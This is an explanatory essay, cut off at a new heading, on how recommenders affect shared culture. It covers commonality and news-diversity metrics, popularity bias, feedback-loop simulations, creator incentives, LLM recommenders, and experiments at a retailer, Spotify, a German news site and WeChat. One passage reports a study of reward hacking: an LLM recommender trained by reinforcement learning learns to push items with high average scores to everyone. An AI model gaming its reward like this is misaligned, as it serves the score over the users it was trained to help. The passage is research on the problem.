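High overlap means people consume the same things, whatever those things are. Ferraro and colleagues needed a measure of whether a whole population gets to know particular kinds of culture, because they want recommenders to serve some of the aims of public broadcasting. *Measuring Commonality in Recommendation of Cultural Content* (Ferraro, 2022) introduced one for films, and Ferraro and colleagues later extended the tests to music and books.

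The measure starts with editors, who choose categories to promote, such as films by women or music from West Africa. For each user, it then asks how much of a category appears in the first k recommendations:

recall(k) = (category items in the first k) ÷ (all items in the category)

Nobody knows where a user will stop reading, so Ferraro and colleagues assume that after each item the user continues with probability γ, which they call patience. The chance of stopping at position k is

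P(k) = (1 − γ)γᵏ⁻¹

A user's familiarity with the category is the recall they can expect to reach:

familiarity = Σ P(k) × recall(k)

On a long list, familiarity is the sum of the chances that the user reaches each item in the category, divided by the number of items in the category. For a category of two films and a patience of 0.9, familiarity is (1 + 0.81) ÷ 2, or about 0.91, if the films are in positions 1 and 3, and about 0.52 if they are in positions 5 and 10.

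Finally, Ferraro and colleagues treat familiarity as the probability that a user knows the category and multiply across all users:

commonality = familiarity of user 1 × familiarity of user 2 × … × familiarity of the last user

Most measures of diversity and fairness average across users, so one person's high score can offset another's low one. Commonality largely prevents this by multiplying users' familiarity scores. If four people each have a familiarity of 0.5, commonality is 0.0625. If two have 0.9 and two have 0.1, the average is still 0.5, but commonality drops to 0.0081, and it would be zero if any one person had no exposure.

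This makes the raw number hard to interpret. If a thousand people each had a familiarity of 0.9, which is excellent, their commonality would be about 10⁻⁴⁶. Ferraro and colleagues therefore work with logarithms and use the measure to rank systems that serve the same users. To combine several categories, they rank the systems within each category and add up the ranks, which ignores how far apart the systems' scores are.

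For our four listeners, commonality depends on what the editors chose. If the editors wanted everyone to know A and B, they have fully succeeded by June, assuming that people read to the end of their lists. If they wanted everyone to know C and D, commonality is zero in both months, even though overlap rises from 0 to 1. Commonality also ignores whether people see the same items within a category. Two people who each see five of ten West African films get the same score whether they see the same five or have no film in common, though in the second case they may have no particular film to discuss.

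Ferraro and colleagues argue that commonality captures something other measures miss. In their tests, its rankings of recommender systems correlated only weakly with rankings by precision, a measure of accuracy, for films (−0.12) and books (0.05), though more strongly for music (0.51). But its rankings correlated at 0.73 to 0.85 with those from a version of intra-list distance, so the two measures put roughly nine in ten pairs of systems in the same order. Ferraro and colleagues attribute much of this agreement to both measures reflecting exposure to the promoted categories, though intra-list distance reflects average exposure and commonality reflects exposure for everybody at once. The researchers chose the categories themselves, in place of editors, and acknowledge that there is no later outcome against which to check the measure.

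### Measures for news, and the democracies behind them

It is even less obvious what a good score would be for news. *Recommenders with a mission* (Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues, 2020) starts from four theories of democracy that the legal scholar Natali Helberger had applied to news recommenders.

Under the liberal theory, citizens know what they need, so a recommender should follow their interests and suit their reading level. Vrijenhoek and colleagues accept that on this view people may read mostly about cats and celebrities, provided they hear about major issues at times such as elections. Under the participatory theory, citizens should take an active part in public life. Readers may get different articles, but these should cover the same important topics, in a form each reader can follow. In the deliberative theory, people reach decisions by weighing opposing arguments, so a recommender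 should present competing views equally and calmly. In the critical theory, calm and consensus can hide injustice, so a recommender should give prominence to marginalised people and allow an angry tone.

The researchers leave the choice of theory to each news organisation and propose five measures whose desirable values depend on that choice. Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues (2022), in *RADio*, then rewrote all five as comparisons between two distributions, one of which comes from a reader's recommendations. The table gives each theory's target for each measure, with a dash where there is none.

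| Measure | What it compares with the reader's list | Liberal | Participatory | Deliberative | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration (topic) | Topics in the reader's history | Low | High | – | – |
| Calibration (complexity) | Difficulty of articles in the reader's history | Low | Low | – | – |
| Fragmentation | News events in another reader's list | High | Low | Low | – |
| Activation | Emotional strength of the available articles | – | Medium | Low | High |
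| Representation | Viewpoints in the available articles | – | In proportion | Equal | Inverse |
| Alternative voices | Minority voices in the available articles | – | Medium | – | High |

A low score means the two distributions are similar. For representation, the entries give the mix of viewpoints each theory calls for: in proportion to their prevalence, in equal shares, or with the most space for the rarest. The dash for the critical theory under fragmentation is either a deliberate change or an omission, since the 2020 paper recommended low fragmentation for that theory too, so that everyone would learn about imbalances of power.

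All five measures use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, here between two distributions P and Q with average M:

JS = H(M) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q)

This is the entropy identity for two people, rearranged. With logarithms to base 2, it runs from 0 to 1, and RADio takes the square root to obtain a proper distance. RADio also weights articles in proportion to 1 ÷ rank, so the top article in a list of three has 55% of the weight.

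Fragmentation is the measure closest to common ground. It groups articles about the same event into a "story chain", so two people who read different reports of one election count as having seen the same story, even though a Jaccard index computed on their articles would be 0. If our four songs were news events, average fragmentation would fall from 1 to 0 between January and June, ignoring the order of the lists. A deliberative editor would welcome this fall, though a liberal one might regret it.

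Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues (2024), in an extended version of *RADio*, tried the measures on records from Microsoft's news site. Four personalised recommenders had fragmentation scores of 0.88 to 0.90, and a system that put the most-clicked articles first scored 0.89, although one would expect a popularity ranking to give everyone the same news. The system could only reorder the articles that the site had already shown each reader, so the lists probably differed before any of the recommenders reordered them. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how much personalisation fragments an audience.

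Random selection had the highest divergence on every measure, including the two that should be high under the critical theory. These scores do not show that picking articles at random challenges the powerful, and the researchers do not claim that they do. One problem is that divergence measures the size of a difference but not its direction. The 2020 version of activation was positive when recommendations were more emotional than the available articles and negative when they were more neutral. In RADio, both give a positive score. Similarly, if half the people mentioned in the available articles belong to minorities, a list that mentions only minorities and a list that mentions none receive the same score for alternative voices. An editor has to look at the distributions themselves to tell which way the recommendations differ.

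The inputs are also crude. Software estimated emotional strength from the wording of articles, and the representation measure counted mentions of politicians and parties rather than what they argued. To measure alternative voices, the researchers treated a person named in an article as a minority voice if the software could not link them to a Wikipedia page. They call this "largely oversimplified". It would count an unknown accountant as a minority voice but leave out a famous civil rights leader.

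Later researchers have kept the names of the measures but changed what they measure. *Democratizing News Recommenders* (2025) defines alternative voices as the divergence between the frames recommended to a reader and those in the reader's history. Frames are the angles from which articles present an issue, so a high score means the recommended articles take unfamiliar angles, regardless of who is speaking. *D-RDW* (2025) sets explicit target values and judges recommenders by how well they meet them, which at least makes the editorial choice visible.

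The representation and alternative voices measures have a further limit when they compare recommendations with the available articles. If a newsroom never writes about a small party, recommendations that leave the party out still match the available articles. The extended *RADio* paper suggests comparing recommendations with something outside the newsroom instead, such as competitors' coverage or the parties' shares in government.

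## Why would a personalised system show people the same things?

A personalised recommender scores the catalogue separately for every user, but several parts of the process still make recommendations alike. Some make one person's list repetitive, so it doesn't cover the full range of what they enjoy, and others steer many people towards the same items.

### Too little data about most items

Popular items have an advantage because the system knows more about them. Suppose a system predicts how much a viewer will like a film from the ratings of people with similar tastes. A hit film has 500 such ratings, which average 4.1 out of 5. A Norwegian documentary has three, which average 4.8. Three high ratings could easily be luck, so engineers often pull averages towards the average for the whole catalogue, a correction known as shrinkage. One simple version adds ten imaginary ratings at the catalogue's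 average, which is 3.5 here:

prediction = (number of ratings × item's average + 10 × 3.5) ÷ (number of ratings + 10)

The documentary's predicted rating drops from 4.8 to 3.8, while the hit's drops only from 4.10 to 4.09. The hit now ranks higher, even if this viewer would have given the documentary 4.8.

Shrinkage makes predictions more accurate on average, because most films with three very high ratings turn out to be less good than those ratings suggest. But it underrates the films that really are that good, so people who would have enjoyed them are less likely to see them recommended. The documentary needs nine ratings at the same average to overtake the hit, and it will collect them slowly if the system doesn't recommend it.

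Models that use embeddings often do something similar during training by penalising large coordinates. An item with little data then stays near the origin, so its dot product with every user's embedding is small. This causes popularity bias, and because the same popular items move up every user's list, the lists also have more items in common.

The strength of the bias depends heavily on the algorithm. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* trained eight recommenders on the same Amazon purchases by 1,021 people. SpectralCF covered only 1.7% of the 1,448 items, or about 25 items for the whole population. SGL covered 71% and was the most accurate of the eight.

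### Scoring items one at a time

One person might get ten near-copies of the same film because the system scores every item separately and picks those with the highest scores, and similar films get similar scores. Thin data does not explain this repetition.

But a list of high-scoring films can still fail a user. Suppose a viewer wants a thriller on six evenings out of ten and a comedy on the other four, and the system can't predict which she wants. If each film's score is its chance of suiting her, every thriller scores 0.6 and every comedy 0.4. The ten highest-scoring films are then all thrillers, so on four evenings out of ten she finds nothing she wants. Replacing one thriller with a comedy would lower the total score from 6.0 to 5.8, but she would find something every evening.

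Each score in this example is correct, but the system wrongly treats ten thrillers as ten separate chances of pleasing her, when they all succeed or fail together. The same happens when the system misjudges someone. If a man buys golf balls as a present and the shop then recommends ten golfing products, one bad guess spoils the whole list.

Scoring items separately lowers within-person diversity, but it need not make people more alike.

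### The feedback loop

Small differences in popularity can grow when a system is trained on data that its own recommendations have influenced. Suppose two songs are equally good, but one had 51 plays last month and the other had 49. The system recommends the song with 51 plays to everyone. If 60% of listeners accept and the rest divide evenly between the two songs, that song gets 80% of the plays this month. When engineers retrain the system, that share looks like evidence that listeners prefer the song, even though the other one would have got 80% if it had started two plays ahead.

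Researchers have mostly studied this loop in simulations, because companies seldom share their data or let outsiders experiment on their users. Anwar and colleagues summarise two influential simulations. In 2009, Daniel Fleder and Kartik Hosanagar simulated consumers and products in a two-dimensional space, and found that collaborative filtering concentrated sales on fewer products. In 2018, Allison Chaney and colleagues simulated users who weighed an item's place in the recommendations against their own sense of its value, and found that users' choices overlapped more over time.

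An experiment by Matthew Salganik and others, which Anwar and colleagues also describe, found a similar effect among real people. Participants saw how popular each song was and could listen to songs and decide whether to download them. The gap between successful and unsuccessful songs widened. The experiment supports one link in the loop, but because participants didn't receive personalised recommendations, it doesn't show whether personalisation strengthens or weakens that link.

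### Two simulated years of shopping and listening

*The Diversity Paradox revisited* presents a more realistic simulation. It starts from records of what people bought on Amazon or played on Last.fm, a service that logs music listening. Simulated versions of these people then make choices for two years, with the same number of choices on the same days as the real people.

The main setting is the adoption rate, the probability that a choice comes from the recommendations. At an adoption rate of 0.2, a shopper picks one item in five from the recommender's list of 20 and chooses the rest independently. Higher-scoring items on the list are more likely to be picked. After each simulated month, the researchers retrain the recommender on the new choices. They ran the simulation at five adoption rates, from 0 to 1, with each of the eight recommenders.

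| | Amazon | Last.fm |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,021 | 366 |
| Items | 1,448 | 9,254 artists |
| Concentration across the catalogue, as adoption rises | Generally increases | Changes little |
| Overlap between people, from no to full adoption | More than doubles with three recommenders | Rises by at most about 15% |
| Variety within each person's choices, as adoption rises | Changes slightly, mostly upwards at high adoption | Rises sharply |
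| Variety within each person's choices, as time passes | Falls | Falls |

The largest effects came from SpectralCF on the Amazon data. The Gini coefficient across the catalogue was 0.71 when shoppers ignored its recommendations and 0.95 when they always followed them. Coffee, the most popular item, sold 36% more at an adoption rate of 0.8 than at 0.2, while electrical outlets sold 86% less. ItemKNN, a simpler method that recommends items often bought alongside a person's earlier purchases, spread some purchases to less popular items instead. On Last.fm, it slightly reduced the overlap between listeners.

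The researchers conclude that the apparent gain in individual variety is "illusory", because each person's variety fell over time at every adoption rate. But it fell even when nobody used the recommendations, so they cannot be the only cause. At any given time, people who relied more on recommendations generally consumed more varied items than people who relied on them less. They had less variety than when the simulation began, but more than they would have had without a recommender.

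The rules for independent choices probably explain much of the decline. The simulation draws 40% of each person's options from current bestsellers, 40% from the items that person has consumed most and only 20% from unfamiliar items. A person who has often bought coffee will keep finding it among the options, so there is a feedback loop even without a recommender.

Part of the decline may come from the measure itself. The simulation appears to calculate each person's Gini coefficient from their whole history, which keeps growing. Suppose half of a shopper's purchases are coffee and a tenth are each of five other products, including tea. When she has bought coffee once and tea once, her coefficient is 0. After 100 purchases it is 0.33, although her habits haven't changed.

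Comparing adoption rates on the same date avoids most of this problem and gives better evidence that some recommenders make people more alike. Even so, the feedback loop may not be the only cause. The three recommenders that more than doubled overlap on Amazon were SpectralCF, DCN-V2 and BPR. Before the simulated choices began, they covered 1.7%, 4.1% and 7.5% of the items, while the other five covered between 39% and 71%. Shoppers who always follow a system that recommends 25 items will buy similar things even if it is never retrained. To separate the effect of the feedback loop from that of low initial coverage, the researchers would need to run the same recommenders without retraining them.

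The Amazon "items" also seem to be kinds of product, such as coffee, rather than brands, so two shoppers would count as overlapping even if one bought instant coffee and the other bought beans. The samples are small and unusual, since they include only people who shared their records and were active for at least three months of each year. Repeating each simulation five times reduces the influence of chance, but it doesn't make 366 Last.fm users representative of all music listeners.

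*A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, an earlier paper by much the same team, simulated 2,191 Amazon shoppers. At full adoption, a recommender called LightGCN raised the overlap between them by 110%, because it recommended only the 20 most popular items. NeuMF, the most accurate recommender tested, reduced overlap by 33%. SpectralCF made shoppers more alike here too, but only moderately. This is another reason for caution, because the same algorithm can have quite different effects on two samples from one dataset, depending on how researchers select the data and train the algorithm.

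Among the 10% of shoppers who made the fewest purchases, variety hardly changed under either LightGCN or NeuMF. The researchers suggest that the systems had too little data about these people to help them. They also acknowledge that their simulated shoppers do not respond to prices, stay loyal to brands or seek novelty for its own sake. The next section covers experiments on real users, including one at Netflix.

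### When people converge without narrowing

Anwar and colleagues also ran a simulation, using the scale of genre on which they base their measures. Each of the 1,000 users has a favourite point on the scale, and most of these points lie near the middle. Each item has a position and a quality that everyone values:

enjoyment = quality − distance between the item and the user's favourite point

Users have only a rough idea of an item's quality and genre, so they also rely on the recommender. One version shows how many people have already chosen each item, and another gives more weight to choices by similar users. Each user picks one new item per round for 100 rounds.

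Both versions made users much more alike but barely changed the average variety of each user's choices. Items near the middle suit the most people, so they are chosen most often and look the most attractive. Users with unusual tastes then move towards the middle, which broadens their range because they now consume popular items alongside their old favourites. Users with mainstream tastes have less reason to leave the middle, and their range narrows. The two changes roughly cancel out in the average.

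When Anwar and colleagues instead told users the exact quality and genre of every item, users became less alike than they were without recommendations, but each user's range narrowed, strengthening the filter bubble. So in this model, users converge because popularity is a poor substitute for knowing what they would enjoy.

These results do not contradict the decline in individual variety in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*. Anwar and colleagues never let users choose the same item twice, so users' choices cannot narrow through repetition. Their simulation also has only 510 items, and each user consumes 100 of them, so a good deal of overlap between users is unavoidable.

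Users' own psychology can also drive the loop. Tang, Huang and Sang (2025), in *When Algorithms Mirror Minds*, model people with confirmation bias, who respond more favourably to whatever fits their existing preferences. In a simplified version of the model, where each item belongs to one category, a person's interest in a category changes each round as follows:

next interest = current interest × (1 + c × category's share of the catalogue)

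Here c combines the strength of the bias with how quickly the system updates its picture of the user. Suppose c is 0.5 and the catalogue is 60% pop and 40% jazz. Interest in pop grows by 30% each round and interest in jazz by 20%. A listener who starts twice as interested in jazz as in pop will be slightly more interested in pop after nine rounds, and over five times more interested after thirty. Other listeners who like pop at all shift the same way, so their tastes become more alike as they narrow.

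Tang and colleagues overstate their result when they call both outcomes inevitable. Their proof of convergence applies only to pairs of users who already lean far enough in the same direction. Under the formula, somebody who dislikes pop comes to dislike it more and moves away from users who like it. The formula also has no term for how personalised the recommendations are, so the convergence it describes would occur even if the system picked items at random. That convergence comes from users' bias and the mix of items in the catalogue. Personalisation did matter in the fuller simulations, which used data from the review site Ciao. The more closely recommendations followed users' interests, the fewer categories they covered.

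### What creators choose to make

All these simulations assume a fixed catalogue, but people who make songs and videos can see what recommenders reward. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people who post learn from ranking what spreads, which gradually changes what is available for anyone to see. If so, a recommender could make content more alike even for people who never use it.

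The incentive does not always favour imitation. Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt (2022), in *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems*, mention musicians who changed the length and structure of their songs in response to Spotify's algorithm and payments. They also mention that personalisation helped make low-budget films for specific audiences possible.

Economists and computer scientists study these incentives by looking for an equilibrium, where no creator would gain by making something else. Yao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *How Bad is Top-K Recommendation under Competing Content Creators?*, imagine an audience with many sports fans and a few travel enthusiasts. Users as a whole are best off if some creators cover sports and others cover travel, but every creator may prefer a share of the larger sports audience.

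Suppose there are 100 sports fans and nine other hobbies with ten fans each. Ten creators each make one kind of video, and the platform shows each user the most relevant video. If all ten creators make sports videos, each gets ten viewers. A creator who switched to travel would also get ten viewers, so nobody has a reason to switch. The 90 people with other hobbies find nothing they like. If each creator had covered a different interest, all 190 people would have been satisfied.

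Yao and colleagues measure the damage by dividing the highest possible total user satisfaction by the lowest total that such competition can produce. In this example, the ratio is 190 ÷ 100, or 1.9. They prove that the ratio stays below 2 in their model, so competition can never destroy more than half of the possible satisfaction. This limit falls if users' choices are less predictable or the platform shows more items, though sometimes only slowly. In one setting, showing five items instead of one lowers the limit from 2 to 1.84.

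Creators in the example will specialise if too many of them compete for the main audience. If there were twenty creators and all of them made sports videos, each would get five viewers, and the first to switch to travel videos would double their audience. Adding creators can therefore increase variety even if the recommender stays the same.

The guarantee depends on how the platform pays creators. Yao and colleagues assume that creators earn more when viewers are more satisfied. Suppose a creator can attract either 50 casual viewers, who each get 0.01 units of enjoyment from the video, or ten enthusiasts, who each get 1 unit. The creator earns more from the enthusiasts if paid by satisfaction (10 against 0.5), but more from the casual viewers if paid by views (50 against 10). They prove that if creators compete for views, the loss to users can be almost total in the worst case. They report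 that platforms use both kinds of reward, and that payment by views is more common for new creators.

Two assumptions make the model more reassuring than it should be. It treats engagement as a measure of satisfaction, which is wrong when people keep consuming things they would rather not, as with the bowl of potato chips that Kleinberg and colleagues describe. It also assumes that the platform can predict exactly how relevant each item is to each user, so it immediately shows the first travel video to all ten travel fans. A real system has little data about a new kind of video, and the creator might give up before the video reaches those fans.

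In the model by Jagadeesan and colleagues, a film can mix categories such as comedy and drama, and each producer chooses how much of each to include. The platform shows each user the film with the highest dot product. A film's cost is the length of its vector raised to a power, called the cost exponent here. The exponent is higher when cost rises faster with quality.

Suppose half the audience cares only about comedy and half only about drama. A film that scores 1 for comedy and 0 for drama has a vector of length 1 and costs 1. A film that scores 1 for both has a vector of length √2.

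| Cost exponent | Cost of one film that scores 1 for both | Cost of two separate films |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.83 | 2 |

Combining the genres is cheaper when the exponent is below 2 and dearer when it is above 2. This matches the result that Jagadeesan and colleagues prove for two equal groups of users whose tastes are at an angle θ to each other. An equilibrium in which everyone makes the same genre exists only if the exponent is no higher than

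2 ÷ (1 − cos θ)

The threshold is 2 for tastes at right angles and 4 for tastes 60 degrees apart, because one film can more easily please both groups when their tastes are closer. Producers are therefore most likely to make the same thing when audiences have similar tastes or when it costs little to please everyone at once. The number of producers doesn't affect the threshold, unlike in the sports example.

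When everyone makes the same genre, that genre is the one that maximises the product of all users' enjoyment. Like commonality, this product falls sharply if any user is neglected, so the shared genre is a compromise that gives every user something. This does not show that users are better off than they would be with a choice of genres. Competition within the shared genre also drives producers' profits to zero, whereas specialists can make a profit because they face fewer direct rivals.

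The platform's own choices also affect how varied content is. Hron and Krauth (2022), in *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms*, found that the diversity of what creators made depended strongly on exploration, which is how often the algorithm tried items other than those with the best scores. Chen, Li and Preuss (2026), in *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms*, model a platform funded by advertising. The platform deliberately shows users some content that they would be better off without, because the attention encourages creators to produce more. In the model, the most able creators also reach people outside their own category, so audiences with different interests would see some of the same creators.

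These models show when creators would benefit from imitation, but they don't measure how much imitation recommenders have caused. Measuring this would require comparing what creators make before and after a change in ranking.

### Recommenders built on language models

People increasingly ask chatbots what to buy or watch. A large language model learns from text in which famous products appear far more often than obscure ones, so it might favour them. It can also give the same answer to everyone who asks the same question.

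Measurements of this concentration vary widely. *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation* (2025) tested seven models, all since superseded, on stocks, mutual funds, cryptocurrencies and savings products. Each model's recommendations had an average Gini coefficient between 0.90 and 0.94, meaning a few products received nearly all of them. But those products differed between models, and the highest overlap between any two models was 0.48 for mutual funds and 0.27 for savings products. If investors used a variety of chatbots, the market as a whole would be less concentrated than any one chatbot's advice.

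*Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* (2026) found a mean Gini coefficient of only 0.30 when it compared ten brands in each of five industries. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since a sample of ten well-known brands leaves out the many products that a model never mentions. Comparing recommendations with company size is more useful, and in every industry they were less concentrated than the market benchmark. Salesforce had 85% of the revenue among the sampled software companies, but the models most often recommended HubSpot, which had less than a tenth of Salesforce's revenue.

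The answers to a single question were much more uniform. For 204 of the 250 questions, at least one of the sampled brands appeared in 80% or more of the answers. Different questions brought up different brands, which kept the overall figures low, but people who asked the same question would mostly hear the same name. An industry can therefore have a low Gini coefficient even when answers to the same question usually name the same brand.

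Telling the model about the user may not vary its recommendations much. *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (2026) found that preferences for brands and cultures persisted across models, topics, repeated questions and descriptions of the user. *The Mental World of Large Language Models in Recommendation* (2025) also found signs of popularity bias when it compared models' errors on popular and less popular items. However, *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) notes that earlier research sometimes found only limited popularity bias. It adds that most studies send questions written by researchers directly to the models instead of testing consumer products. A shopping assistant that searches the web or remembers earlier conversations might answer differently.

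Companies can also train a language model to recommend items. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders* how this can introduce sameness that was not there before. They first trained a small language model on people's purchase histories. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a conventional collaborative filtering model scored each item the language model proposed, and training adjusted the language model to earn higher scores.

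Li and colleagues divided each score into two parts:

score = item's average score across users + this user's difference from that average

Suppose a shampoo has an average score of 5 and a brush has an average of 1. One user scores the shampoo 1 point below its average and the brush 2 points above. The shampoo still ranks higher for her, 4 to 3, although she likes it less than most people do and likes the brush more than most people do. A language model can therefore score well by learning which items have high averages and recommending them to everyone.

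To test this, the researchers trained versions of the model on each part separately. For 15,750 people who bought beauty products on Amazon, the table shows how many different items appeared at the top of at least one person's list, and how often a person's next purchase was among the first ten recommendations.

| Scores used in reinforcement learning | Different items in first place | Next purchase in top ten |
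|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 1,317 | 8.5% |
| Random numbers | 1,313 | 8.5% |
| Full score | 837 | 8.4% |
| Item's average only | 32 | 3.2% |
| User's difference only | 1,830 | 8.1% |

Random scores changed almost nothing, so reinforcement learning did not cause the concentration by itself. The items' averages caused much of it. For sports products, the full score reduced the number of different items ranked first from 840 to 169. Accuracy for beauty products hardly changed, so a company that checked only accuracy could have missed the problem.

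When the conventional model ranked the beauty products itself, it put 3,407 different items in first place, so it was not simply the source of the sameness. It distinguished between users, but the language model trained on its scores learned more about what suits people in general than about what suits each person. Li and colleagues found that an item's average score was related to its popularity, though the two are not quite the same.

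Newer designs might resist the feedback loop better. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studied recommenders that give each item a sequence of codes and generate the codes one at a time, as a language model generates words. If the model starts to favour one opening code, it favours all the items whose sequences begin with that code.

Yang and colleagues ran these systems through 15 rounds of recommendation, choice and retraining, with up to 20,000 simulated shoppers. Compared with conventional systems, the generative ones kept each shopper's recommendations more varied and made shoppers alike more slowly. However, the generative systems still came to rely on a narrower set of codes. The set narrowed more when the codes reflected which items the same people bought than when they reflected what the items were. Larger models also kept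 recommending more of the niche items.

The shoppers in this simulation were language models, each given a profile based on a real person's purchases. They had to choose one item from every list, so they could not leave or look elsewhere. If language models favour certain brands, as the audits of chatbots suggest, some of the convergence may come from the simulated shoppers rather than the recommender.

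## Do recommenders in use make consumption more alike?

Researchers who run simulations have to assume how people respond to recommendations, but companies can measure it by giving randomly chosen customers different recommendations and comparing what each group buys, plays or reads. Random assignment makes the groups similar at the start, so differences too large to be chance must come from the recommendations.

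Whether an experiment finds that a recommender makes consumption more alike depends heavily on what the recommender is compared with. Researchers have compared recommenders with bestseller lists, a human editor, articles shared by friends, an older version of the same recommender, and no recommendations at all.

### Compared with no recommendations

In August 2013, a large North American retailer tested two collaborative filtering recommenders on its Canadian website for two weeks. Lee and Hosanagar (2019), in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, analysed what 1,138,238 visitors did across 82,290 products. About a tenth of the visitors saw a panel of products that people who viewed the same item had also viewed. Another tenth saw products that people who bought the item had also bought, and the rest saw no panel.

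The panels increased sales. Figures in an earlier manuscript of the paper, Lee and Hosanagar (2017), work out to about 5% more purchases per visitor with either panel. But they also concentrated sales. The Gini coefficient across the shop's 963 narrow product categories was higher with either panel than without one, and highest with the panel based on purchases. The same was true of individual products.

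Group size could have distorted this comparison. Visitors without a panel bought 10,910 different products and those with the purchase-based panel bought 2,825, but the first group was over six times as large. The researchers therefore drew 1,000 random samples from the larger group to correct for the difference in size.

Unpopular products sold more than they would have without recommendations, but popular products gained even more. Suppose a shop's sales of kettles rise from 1,000 to 1,100 and its sales of fondue sets rise from 100 to 105. Fondue sets' share of sales falls from 9.1% to 8.7%, so aggregate diversity falls even though the shop sells more fondue sets.

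Lee and Hosanagar found no clear change in the variety of each person's purchases, but they had little to measure, because most buyers bought only one item in the two weeks studied. They also computed each buyer's Gini coefficient across all 963 categories, including those the person never bought from. Someone who buys from one category scores 0.9990 and someone who buys equally from two scores 0.9979, so the averages for all three groups were close to 0.998.

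A more informative analysis, of which products people bought together, found that recommendations helped shoppers explore products that were new to them, but that similar shoppers ended up exploring the same kinds of product.

### Compared with bestsellers

Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020), in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, found almost the reverse on Spotify. Their two-week experiment in spring 2019 involved 852,937 subscribers in 17 countries who had never played or followed a podcast on the service. Everyone saw a shelf of ten podcasts. For roughly half of them, a neural network chose the podcasts using their music history and demographic details. The others saw the ten most popular among users of the same gender, age group and country.

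Personalisation increased podcast streams per user by 28.9%. Among people who streamed at least one podcast, average entropy across Spotify's 13 podcast categories was 11.5% lower with personalised suggestions. To measure the difference between users, Holtz and colleagues compared each listener's mix of categories with the average mix:

difference between users = average over listeners of (1 − cos(listener's mix, average mix))²

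The difference between listeners' mixes, which is 0 if everyone has the same mix, was 6% higher with personalised suggestions (0.753 against 0.710). Streams were also less concentrated on the most popular shows, with a Gini coefficient across the top 1,000 podcasts of 0.64 with personalisation and 0.69 without it. Listeners therefore seemed to have narrower tastes but less in common, the combination Pariser feared.

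However, the entropy result does not prove that personalisation narrowed anyone's listening. Somebody who plays no podcasts has an entropy of 0, so Holtz and colleagues left out everyone who had streamed nothing. But personalisation increased the number of people who tried a podcast by 36%, so the averages cover different sets of people. Suppose ten people in each group would listen to podcasts whatever they were recommended, and each divides their time equally between two categories, for an entropy of 0.69. If personalised suggestions persuade four more people to try one podcast each, the average entropy among listeners drops to 0.50, although the original ten have not changed their habits. When the average includes everybody, personalisation raised entropy by 21%, mainly because more people listened to podcasts.

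Holtz and colleagues therefore tried to estimate the effect on people who would have listened to podcasts with or without personalised recommendations. They could not tell who these people were in the personalised group, so they estimated each user's chance of being one from gender, age and how long the user had held an account. They estimated that personalisation lowered entropy by 0.07, about as much as in the simple comparison. This makes a real narrowing more likely, but the method assumes that nothing else distinguishes people who would have listened anyway from those who needed a personalised suggestion. Curiosity, for example, could affect both whether people try podcasts and how widely they listen.

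Podcasts with several category labels cause another problem, because Holtz and colleagues split each stream equally among the labels. One stream of *World's Best Parents*, which has four labels, gives an entropy of 1.39 on its own. If the personalised shelf contained more podcasts with a single label, entropy would fall even if people's interests stayed equally broad. The researchers could not tell how much of the difference came from this.

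The effects shrank quickly after the experiment, perhaps because two weeks of personalised suggestions do not change people's tastes. But Spotify also removed the shelf for a while and then gave the personalised version to everyone, so neither group's later behaviour shows what years of such recommendations would do.

### Compared with an editor or friends

A news site can have an editor choose articles instead of a recommender. *The Editor and the Algorithm* (Claussen, Peukert and Sen, 2021) compared the two on a large German news site from December 2017 to May 2018. The editor chose the order of about 80 articles on the home page. In randomly selected sessions, an algorithm used the reader's past clicks and current trends among all readers to replace the fourth article with another from the page. Each session was randomized separately, so the same reader could see the editor's choice in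 one session and the algorithm's in another.

The algorithm did worse than the editor with readers it had little data on. It got 18.5% more clicks on the fourth position from readers who had visited about 50 times. It also narrowed what people read there. Claussen and colleagues computed a Herfindahl–Hirschman index for each reader across broad subjects such as politics, sport and finance, and found that it was 6% higher when the algorithm chose. Readers who had narrow interests before the experiment came to read even more narrowly.

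The effect was larger for frequent visitors. Claussen and colleagues interpret this as the algorithm reinforcing preferences over time, but frequent visitors may also differ from occasional ones in other ways. The fourth position received only about 3% of the site's clicks, so the experiment hardly changed anyone's overall reading. It cannot show what would happen if the algorithm arranged the entire page.

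*Algorithms vs. Peers* (Huang, Ji and Lin, 2025) compared algorithmic and friend-shared article feeds on the Chinese social media platform WeChat. The researchers divided 2,141,267 users into three groups for two weeks in January 2022. One group got articles chosen by an algorithm, one got articles shared by friends with the friends' names shown, and one got articles shared by friends without the names. Each article had one of 60 subject labels. The researchers counted an article as unfamiliar if the user had not clicked on anything with that label in the previous month.

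The algorithm showed people about 1.3% fewer unfamiliar articles than their friends did. But the articles people clicked on were 2.8% more likely to be unfamiliar when they came from the algorithm than when they came from friends whose names were hidden. Showing the friends' names made the clicked articles from friends only 0.7% more likely to be unfamiliar.

These results are consistent if the algorithm is better at finding unfamiliar articles that a person will like. Suppose friends share 100 articles, 32 of them unfamiliar, and a user opens two unfamiliar articles and eight familiar ones. The algorithm offers 100 articles, only 30 of them unfamiliar, but the user opens three of those and nine familiar ones. Unfamiliar articles fall from 32% to 30% of the articles shown but rise from 20% to 25% of those opened.

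Huang and colleagues say that their findings challenge the idea that algorithms create filter bubbles. The findings are good evidence that this algorithm did better than friends at getting people to open unfamiliar articles, but a filter bubble is a narrowing over time, and the findings cover only two weeks. The definition of "unfamiliar" is also broad. It depends on what users had clicked on in the previous month, an average of only 12.5 articles, so a keen gardener who had not read about gardening for five weeks would count as new to the subject. Two of the three researchers list an affiliation with WeChat's parent company, Tencent.

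Neither the German experiment nor the Chinese one tested whether readers became more like each other.

### Compared with an older recommender

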